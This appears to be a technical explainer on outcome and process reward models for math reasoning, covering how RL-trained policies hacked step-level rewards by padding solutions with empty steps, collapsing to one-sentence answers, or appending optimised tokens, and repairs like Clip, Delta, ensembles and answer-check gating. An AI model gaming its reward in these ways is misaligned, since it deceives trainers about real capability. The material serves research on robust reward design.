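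To train the reward models, the team sampled 16 solutions per question from a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. The PRM's step labels came from the hard estimate, with eight continuations per step. The PRM itself started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as the policy. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding:

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
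|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Answer check | 30.58% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.57% |
| Answer check and raw PRM scores, epoch 1 | 11.16% |
| Answer check and normalised PRM scores, epoch 2 | 29.66% |
| Answer check and normalised PRM scores, epoch 5 | 12.36% |

The ORM made no difference, probably because it estimates what the answer check already measures exactly. The raw PRM scores cut accuracy to less than half of the starting model's within one epoch, even though the policy still got a reward for right answers.

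The solutions had become much longer, with many more steps. On a problem that asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the PRM scored the first five steps of the solution between 0.93 and 0.98. The policy then kept writing "steps" that consisted of a single word or an emoji. Those that Gao, Xu and colleagues print scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many that the solution's total reward was about 146.

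The policy can raise its score by padding a solution with empty steps, because each step's score adds to the reward. A right answer was worth 5, and six empty steps scoring 0.9 each add more than that (5.4), as do 42 steps scoring only 0.12 each (5.04). In the Tyrion problem, suppose Solution A, which is correct, has two steps scoring 0.9 each, so it earns 1.8 + 5 = 6.8. Suppose Solution C, which gives the wrong answer 10, has two steps scoring 0.2 each, so it earns 0.4. Adding eight empty steps at 0.9 each raises C to 7.6, above A. The policy could pad A as well, but as the padding grows, a smaller share of the reward depends on the answer.

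DeepSeekMath normalised the scores, but this only delayed the collapse, and accuracy dropped sharply from the third epoch. A step that scores above the average still gets a positive reward after normalisation, so the policy can raise its total reward by adding such steps.

### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and cuts off anything above zero:

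new reward = min(score − η, 0)

With this rule, steps that score above η earn 0 and worse steps lose points, so adding steps can't raise the total.

Delta instead replaces each step's score by the difference from the next one. In a solution with K steps whose scores are r₁, r₂ and so on, the rewards are

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before step K − 1
- rₖ for step K − 1
- 0 for the last step, which the answer check already covers

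Added together, all the scores except the first cancel out:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = r₁

However many steps the policy adds after the first, the total stays at r₁. Here is a solution with two empty steps in the middle, using invented scores and a threshold of 0.85:

| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Useful step | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
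| Empty step | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty step | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Final answer | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4.20** | **−0.20** | **0.90** |
| Total without the empty steps | 2.40 | −0.20 | 0.90 |

Padding raises the total of the raw scores by 1.8 but leaves the other two totals unchanged.

Each repair has its own weakness. Clip doesn't penalize a solution for having fewer steps, so only the reward for the answer keeps the policy from skipping work. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to rₖ by the same cancelling. An empty step that scores 0.9 therefore still brings its own tokens more credit than a useful step that scores 0.7, although a string of empty steps brings no more than a single one. Applying Clip and then Delta largely removes this advantage, because every step that scores above the threshold gets the same credit.

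The repairs stopped the collapse:

| Reward | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The best result with greedy decoding is only 0.86 points above the answer check, or 43 problems out of 5,000, and that could be chance. The team also compared the two rewards on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, the average gain on MATH across all six models was about 0.4 points, and one model did slightly worse. With random sampling, every model improved, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The benefit is probably real, but it is small considering that it requires training a PRM and running it on every step.

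### Step scores as the only reward

Without an answer check, nothing limits the gap between score and accuracy. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems, using GRPO rather than PPO, with the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. They summarize the result as scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two PRMs they tried failed in quite different ways.

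Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so the researchers used its score after the last step as the reward. The score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to find the first mistake, so the reward was its lowest step score. This rose to 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which scored highly because it contained no mistake. Taking the minimum makes padding useless, but it also means that each added step of real math can lower the score but never raise it. For example, a solution with steps scoring 0.97, 0.90 and 0.95 gets 0.90, less than the 1.0 for the single sentence.

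To find out where Skywork's higher scores came from, the team had the policy solve the 2025 AIME problems and then reworded its solutions without changing the math:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |

Rewording the policy's solutions removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain in score, so 43% of the gain came from style. Rewording alone seems to have little effect, because in the same paper's tests on ordinary solutions it lowered the score from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. Most of the remaining 57% may come from content that only looks like progress, because the trained policy still got almost all of the problems it had practised on wrong.

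This is a harsh test because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve hardly any AIME problems, so it had little chance to raise its score by solving them. On easier problems, the same PRMs would probably have done less damage.

### KL and length penalties

The standard defence is the KL penalty, but it didn't help in the padding experiment, where its coefficient was 0.1. Six empty steps added 5.4 points, so the logarithm in the penalty, ln(π / ρ), would have to reach 54 to cancel them. The policy could make the padding about 10²³ times as likely as before and still gain reward after the penalty.

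Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the coefficient on the KL penalty. A higher coefficient made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the training early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Penalising length fails in a similar way, although it seems a more direct answer to padding. Gao, Xu and colleagues padded a solution to a word problem about baseball cards by adding nonsense steps, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence. Even with a length penalty, all three padded versions earned a higher total reward than the original once there was enough padding. Their formula subtracts k × c points from step k. With c = 0.05, an empty step that scores 0.9 still adds to the total reward up to step 17, so a short solution has plenty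 of room for padding. A larger c would also punish long solutions that need their steps.

Averaging the rewards over the steps is a little better, but it still gave a higher score to the version that repeated its last sentence. For example, two steps that score 0.9 and 0.6 average 0.75, and adding four empty steps that each score 0.9 would raise the average to 0.85.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, found that solutions kept getting longer during GRPO when the reward was the minimum, average or maximum of the step scores. They got shorter solutions with a weighted average that gives early steps more weight and shrinks as the number of steps grows. Outside math, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length didn't fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

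### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models score the same solution, a policy has to exploit errors in all of them at once. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combines their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If four models score an empty step 0.9 and the fifth scores it 0.1, the average is 0.74, but the lowest score is 0.1.

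"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" repeated the gold-model experiment on general instructions with smaller models, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between people. For best-of-N, the two cautious rules for combining reward model scores practically eliminated overoptimisation, while the plain average did not when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation, and removing it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse.

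An ensemble only helps where its members disagree. If all five models score an empty step 0.9, taking the lowest score still gives 0.9. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that survived because all the reward models made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, but they didn't eliminate the problem. PRMs for math often share a base model, training problems and labelling method, so they may well also overrate empty steps in the same way.

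Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs that fail in different ways. For example, a PRM that estimates the chance of success should give a low score to a single sentence with no math. They didn't test such a combination in training.

### Retraining the reward model

The overoptimisation curve also gives an estimate of what it could be worth to retrain the reward model on the policy's new text as training goes on. If the policy covers the distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with a fresh reward model every time, the total gain is

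k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. In the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4 from 1.23 to 4.0. That forecast is certainly optimistic for math. Gao, Schulman and Hilton assume, without testing, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula also breaks down for very short distances, so the benefit can't keep growing with k. Retraining doesn't help with random noise in the score, which affects α.

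The result depends on where the new labels come from. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) updates the PRM and the policy in turn, without step labels. Each update raises the PRM's scores for a set of expert solutions and lowers them for the policy's own solutions, so a new trick loses its reward soon after the policy begins to use it. However, the method needs an expert solution for each training problem, and these are harder to obtain than final answers. When people do the labelling, it would help to know which solutions are most worth their time. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing what to label by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

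### Tying the step scores to the outcome

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) redefines the step score. Its conditional reward model (CRM) estimates h, the chance that a step contains the first mistake that makes the right answer unreachable. The reward for the step is ln(1 − h). If h is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 for three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.02, which add up to −0.18. The estimated chance that the whole solution is right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.84, and the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of that chance. An empty step can't raise the sum, and ten empty steps with h = 0.01 would lower it by 0.10.

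Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLOO on 57,000 math problems. With an ordinary process reward model (PRM) as the only reward, the policy soon wrote long, repetitive solutions. The researchers measured repetition as the share of word pairs or triples that had already appeared in the text, so a four-word phrase repeated ten times scores about 0.90. With the PRM, this share came close to its maximum of 1 while accuracy fell. Training stayed stable with CRM.

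| Reward | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| PURE's lowest-score rule | 76.0% | 36.7% | 26.6% | 70.0% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 39.3% | 43.3% | 67.5% |
| Answer check | 76.2% | 38.0% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Answer check and PURE | 82.4% | 41.3% | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Answer check and CRM | 80.4% | 42.1% | 33.3% | 72.5% |

CRM beat the answer check on these four test sets and on two others, even though its reward doesn't use the answers to the training problems. However, the margins are small, at eight problems on MATH500 and four out of 30 on AIME 2024. Most of the AIME lead disappeared when the team added the answer check to CRM, so some of it was probably luck. The answer-check run that CRM beat may also have been weak, since Cheng and colleagues' run with the same base model scored about three points higher on MATH500.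 CRM still depends on reference answers, because its training labels came from the Math-Shepherd data.

It is also unclear why CRM stays stable. When the researchers used the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which also makes every reward zero or negative, the solutions shrank to almost nothing. The same happened when they used 1 − h instead of log(1 − h). They held CRM fixed during training, so nothing would correct its scores if a longer run led the policy to text that CRM overrates.

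### Keeping the answer check in charge

The safest approach so far is to let the step scores influence training only within limits set by the answer check. Even with a large weight on the right answer, the sum of the step scores needs an upper limit, as the padding experiment showed.

Li and colleagues give a right answer a weight of 4 and the process reward model (PRM) score a weight of 3. The PRM score can't exceed 1, so a wrong solution earns at most 3 from its steps, less than the 4 for a right answer. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the same model on which Tiwari and colleagues' policy scored above 0.8 with almost no right answers. Li and colleagues' stronger policy improved from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH500. The two experiments used different policies and training problems, so the answer check may not account for all of the difference in results.

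Other methods use the step scores only to rank solutions that are already correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes two of them. Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code, adds the step reward only if the outcome is correct, and PAPO uses it only to compare the reasoning of correct solutions. This suits a case like solutions A and B to the Tyrion problem, where the answers match and only the working differs. But wrong solutions get no credit for good steps, so the policy learns nothing from a nearly correct attempt. The policy can also still raise its score by padding correct solutions if the method adds up the step scores.

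Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give wrong solutions some credit by subtracting their average PRM score before adding the bonus. But when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong, the answer check scores them all the same, so PRM scores alone determine which ones the policy learns to imitate. This happens most often on hard problems, where PRM scores are least reliable.

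## Which errors in arithmetic reasoning can the reward model detect?

PPO can only discourage mistakes that lower the reward model's score. Most mistakes that change the final answer lower it, but a solution can also contain mistakes that leave the answer unchanged. The table sorts the errors into five kinds, with examples from the problem about Tyrion's masks (two changes per outing, three outings a day, two days, 12 masks).

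| Error | Example | Answer check | Calculator | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 6 × 2 = 14 | Catches it if the final answer is wrong | Prevents it | Usually gives a low score | Usually gives a low score |
| Wrong operation or set-up | Solution C: 2 + 3 = 5 masks a day | Catches it unless another mistake cancels it | No help | Often gives a low score | Often gives a low score |
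| Misread question | Working out one day instead of two: 6 | Catches it | No help | Best when a number conflicts with the question | Best when a number conflicts with the question |
| False sentence beside right numbers | Solution B: "there are 2 days in a day" | Misses it | No help | Learns from labels that call B right, but may still score it low | Learns to catch it, with many misses |
| Missing or needless step | Writing 12 with no working, or adding a sum that nothing uses | Misses it if the answer is right | No help | Labels ignore it | Weak |

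The kinds of error overlap. C's 2 + 3 could come from choosing the wrong operation or from misreading "every time he goes out". Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered sorting errors by type intractable, so in *ProcessBench* they asked annotators only to locate the first error.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *VerifyBench* that rule-based answer checks also reject some correct answers written in unusual forms, but this seldom matters on GSM8K.

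### What a calculator takes over

In GSM8K solutions, a calculator program does the arithmetic marked for it, so the results are almost always right. For each marked calculation, the reward model only has to judge whether it was the right one for the problem, because the program would compute 2 + 3 as accurately as 2 × 3.

Uesato and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen solutions from a policy that they had trained with SFT and then with an ORM. The ORM had also picked each of these solutions from 96 samples. Two of the ten have wrong answers, although every marked sum in them is correct:

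- A bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and 110 miles south. The solution adds all three distances to get 446 miles between its two homes, but the 36 should be subtracted, which gives 374.
- Lorraine trades stickers for buttons, and the problem asks how many buttons she ends up with. The solution counts three stickers that she kept and leaves out nine buttons that she received.

The solution to the bird problem uses a wrong operation, and the solution to the Lorraine problem is based on a misreading of what to count. The ORM ranked both above the alternatives, so it can miss these kinds of error.

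Calculation errors can also go undetected if the policy doesn't use the markup properly. In the problem for another of the ten solutions, six jellyfish, 1/15 of those in a tank, change colour. The solution gives the total as 15/(1/15) = 90 jellyfish. The total is right, but it should be calculated as 6/(1/15); 15/(1/15) is 225. If the policy had used the markup for this step, the calculator would have inserted 225, and the answer check would probably have caught the error.

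A different policy, trained only on the answer check, made a copying mistake in a problem about a leaking boat. It wrote 80 × 0.2 in the text but 80 × 0.02 in the calculator markup. The calculator correctly returned 1.6, and the policy wrote in its last sentence that the boat took on 1.6 litres, but it gave the correct final answer, 16, on the next line. The calculator evaluates only the expression it receives, but a simple program could catch this mistake by comparing the text with the markup.

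### Why an ORM can check steps

Uesato and colleagues tested their ORM on 162 held-out solutions with 913 steps, and its agreement was 85% with human step labels and 77% with final-answer labels. They suspect the difference arises because judging steps is easier than working out the answer.

Part of the gap could arise even if the ORM cannot check steps. Suppose a policy's first step is always correct and 70% of its solutions reach the right answer. An ORM that has learned only this success rate gives the first step 0.70, which counts as a prediction of "right" if the cut-off is 0.5. This prediction always matches the human label for the step, but it matches the final-answer label only 70% of the time because the other solutions fail later.

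The last step gives a cleaner test because no later step can introduce an error. At that step, the two labels differ only when the answer is right but some step is wrong, as in B. The ORM still agreed more often with the human labels, so it must have scored more than half of these solutions low. That supports the explanation, although a set of 162 solutions can't contain many like B.

Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to math, because wrong steps there rarely lead to right answers. If they often did, the ORM would learn from the labels to score wrong steps highly.

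Their own examples show how a wrong step and a right answer can occur together. Annotators had faulted five randomly chosen solutions that had right answers. Two of these have no real mistake: the one with the empty line in the starfish problem, and one whose markup shows $0.10 as 0.10000000000000002. The other three do:

- In the problem about Sam's bread, two mistakes cancel out.
- In the boat problem, the last sentence contradicts the final answer.
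- In a problem about a class with 30 boys, the solution claims that there are 3 boys and repeats this in line after line. It then multiplies 3 by 30 to get the right number of girls, and ends with the right total, 123.

The mistakes combine to produce the answer only in Sam's case. In the other two cases, as in B, the policy wrote something false but still reached the right number.

Such solutions are rare on grade-school problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training check solutions from 12 open models. Among solutions with a right final answer, the share with a wrong step rose with difficulty:

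| Problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The condition that Uesato and colleagues describe therefore seems to hold for word problems but not for olympiad problems. Part of the rise may be because the annotators also counted a missing justification as an error. The MATH figure also conflicts with the near-zero rate that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports using a language-model judge.

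### Changing one thing at a time

A perturbation test changes one feature of a solution or its question and records how much the score moves. Tiwari and colleagues did this with two PRMs of 7 billion parameters, starting from the solutions in ProcessBench. GPT-4o made the changes and checked them, and the researchers inspected by hand the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score:

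| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption into the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both PRMs correctly ignored the change of wording but reacted strongly when the numbers in the question no longer matched those in the solution. Many misreadings would produce the same kind of mismatch.

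The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret, because the paper's text and its averages conflict. According to the text, Skywork's scores mostly fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changed, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Skywork's scores fell by 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of them could have fallen by 0.8 or more. Either way, at least one of the two PRMs often gave a high score to a solution that answered a different question.

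The inserted assumptions are the closest match to B's false sentence. In one example, the insertion adds to a step about a remainder that a and b are both greater than 20, which nothing in the problem supports. Qwen's scores either dropped by about 1 or hardly moved. If those were the only two outcomes, an average change of −0.78 would mean that it missed roughly one insertion in five.

Skywork lowered its score by only 0.15 on average. It estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a false assumption that later steps ignore barely affects that chance. The small drop may therefore reflect the chance of success fairly accurately, but it doesn't help someone who wants sound reasoning.

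Tiwari and colleagues also used gradient-based optimisation to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME competition problems when appended to them. The tokens raised the average score from the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the scores of eight solutions to other AIME problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were typically formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore", and added no new reasoning. The attack raised the larger Skywork model's scores only slightly and didn't work on Qwen.

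### Consistency and validity

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and depend much less on understanding the problem. They had reward models score 32 solutions to each question before and after removing or changing part of the input. Scores changed least when the whole question was removed and most when its numbers were changed, especially on GSM8K.

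Removing the question also made little difference to best-of-N. Choosing among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter math model, a Skywork PRM picked a correct one on 96.9% of GSM8K problems with the question in its input and 96.1% without it. On MATH500, the figures were 85.4% with the question and 86.0% without it.

This doesn't show that the PRM ignores the question when it has one, since changing the numbers did have an effect. A written solution also repeats most of the story, so a reader can learn from solution A that Tyrion changes masks twice per outing and goes out three times a day. The selection test was also easy, because the policy solved 95.7% of GSM8K problems without help. Without the question, a PRM can still catch an arithmetic error, but not a solution that misreads the story and then reasons correctly from that misreading. Such solutions may have been rare.

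Xu and colleagues also found that scores changed more when they removed all the working and left only the boxed answer than in any of their other truncation tests. This supports the idea that reward models check steps instead of solving the problem, because a model that could work out the answer itself wouldn't need the steps.

"Consistency" describes this evidence well. Sound reasoning is consistent, so checking for consistency catches many real errors, including numbers that don't match the question. But a solution can be consistent and still wrong. The bird solution, for example, doesn't contradict itself, and all its numbers come from the question or from correct sums.

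### Finding the first wrong step

The table shows how well models do this on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, and gives their F1 scores on Omni-MATH, the benchmark's hardest part. *GPRM* lists the separate accuracies used to calculate the F1 scores.

| Model | Finds the first error | Passes a correct solution | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (PRM, automatic labels) | 32.4% | 91.7% | 47.9 | 23.8 |
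| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM, human labels) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| GPRM-14B (writes a check) | 62.3% | 93.4% | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (general model) | 72.5% | 96.9% | 82.9 | 43.0 |
| o1-mini (general reasoning model) | 88.9% | 97.9% | 93.2 | 82.4 |

The general models received only a prompt asking them to check each step. Both did better than the three specialised models in the table on grade-school problems. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 87.3, between Llama and o1-mini. Since o1-mini dates from 2024, current reasoning models probably do better.

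These figures measure both detecting an error and locating it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from a step's position alone could locate the first error in at most 19.3% of flawed GSM8K solutions. Two small general models, told that each solution contained an error, located it in 52.0% and 48.5% of cases. Math-Shepherd's 32.4% is not far above guessing, though it had the harder task of also deciding whether there was an error.

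The GSM8K part also provides little evidence about solutions like B. Of its 207 flawed solutions, 200 have a wrong final answer, which an answer check would catch. The other seven have a right answer and a wrong step, so a model could miss all of them and lose only about three percentage points of accuracy on flawed solutions.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) extends step-level tests to open-ended problems at the frontier of math. *SAPO* (2026) adds 3,786 solutions to GSM8K problems, in which GPT-4o marked the first wrong step. These marks were filtered for reliability, but some are probably still wrong, since GPT-4o scores only 79.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

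### Results by kind of error

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested PRMs on separate kinds of error. They had GPT-4o insert a chosen flaw into correct solutions from PRM800K. Volunteers checked a tenth of the results and found more than 92% of the changes correct. The test has 6,216 cases. Random guessing scores 50 on its combined measure.

| Flaw | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPRM-14B |
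|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that is false | 84.8 | 73.7 | 80.3 |
| A step that contradicts another | 85.0 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| A subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| A missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| A needless step | 80.2 | 50.4 | 69.5 |
| All nine categories | 83.8 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

The Qwen model scores well above chance on false and contradictory steps, less so on missing conditions, and at chance on needless steps. A needless step contains nothing false, so a model that learned only whether steps are correct has no basis for scoring it lower. PPO policies have exploited this by adding empty steps to their solutions.

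Whether a step is needless also depends on what comes later. If a solution to Tyrion's problem begins with "there are 7 days in a week", a PRM that reads from left to right can't check whether a later step uses the 7. *GPRM* also reads the later steps, which may explain its lead in this category. Including them reduced the share of cases in which its method put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped treating useful detours as mistakes.

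PRMBench uses MATH problems with planted errors, so its scores may not show how well a reward model detects the mistakes a policy makes on word problems. The scores also depend on the set-up. *GPRM* reports a score of 67.4 for GenPRM-7B, but Agrawal and colleagues report 50.5.

A PRM's PRMBench score is only weakly related to its best-of-N accuracy. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to each problem from MATH and OlympiadBench. Math-Shepherd-7B scores 47.0 on PRMBench, worse than guessing, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 65.5, yet they chose a right answer at nearly the same rate, 74.3% and 73.4% of the time. Choosing answers well is therefore poor evidence that a PRM would notice B's false sentence.

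### A score predicts a label

These weaknesses come mostly from the labels. A reward model learns to predict the label a solution would get from an annotator or an answer key, so it tends to miss the errors they miss. Human step labels omit errors that the rubric doesn't cover or the annotator overlooks. Zheng and colleagues suspect that labels derived from continuations are one reason PRMs like Math-Shepherd do badly on ProcessBench.

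*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives further evidence that training labels matter. On ProcessBench, the strongest model overall was trained on large-scale step labels, and a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1 score.

Human labels are the best available, but they record a judgement. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) accurately describes the benefit of step rewards as reasoning that is "endorsed by humans", which is a weaker property than being correct. Even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated, one in a hundred solutions that it scores at 0.99 is wrong, and the score doesn't show which one.

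### Exact calculation and formal proof

No reward model gives a guarantee comparable to that of a calculator or a proof assistant. A calculator gives the exact result of a sum, apart from tiny rounding errors with decimals. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, so if it accepts a proof, the statement follows from the stated assumptions.

But the guarantee covers only the formal statement. For Tyrion's masks, a simple statement to prove is

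2 × 3 × 2 = 12

A proof assistant would accept a proof of this. It would also accept a proof of

(2 + 3) × 2 = 10

Both statements are true. Solution C is wrong because its sum doesn't match the story, and the story isn't part of the formal statement.

The formal version could also define masks per outing and outings per day, with a rule that masks per day is their product. C's addition would then break the rule. But whoever writes that rule has already decided that the two numbers should be multiplied, which is the main thing the problem tests.

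A program that tracks units could catch some errors. In C, the 2 is masks per outing and the 3 is outings per day, so the program would reject their sum. It would accept the bird solution, which adds miles to miles, and it would depend on someone attaching the right unit to each number. None of these tools checks the sentences between the calculations, so all of them would accept B's arithmetic and miss its false claim.

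*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) says that checking methods that work for formalised mathematics are hard to extend to reasoning in ordinary language, particularly where a problem has implicit constraints. Word problems have many of these. The answer to Tyrion's problem, for example, depends on the unstated assumptions that he changes his mask the same number of times on every outing and that both days are alike.

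Checking whether an equation matches the story therefore requires reading the problem. The stored answer of 12 can be used to detect the error in C only because a person had already read the problem and decided to multiply.
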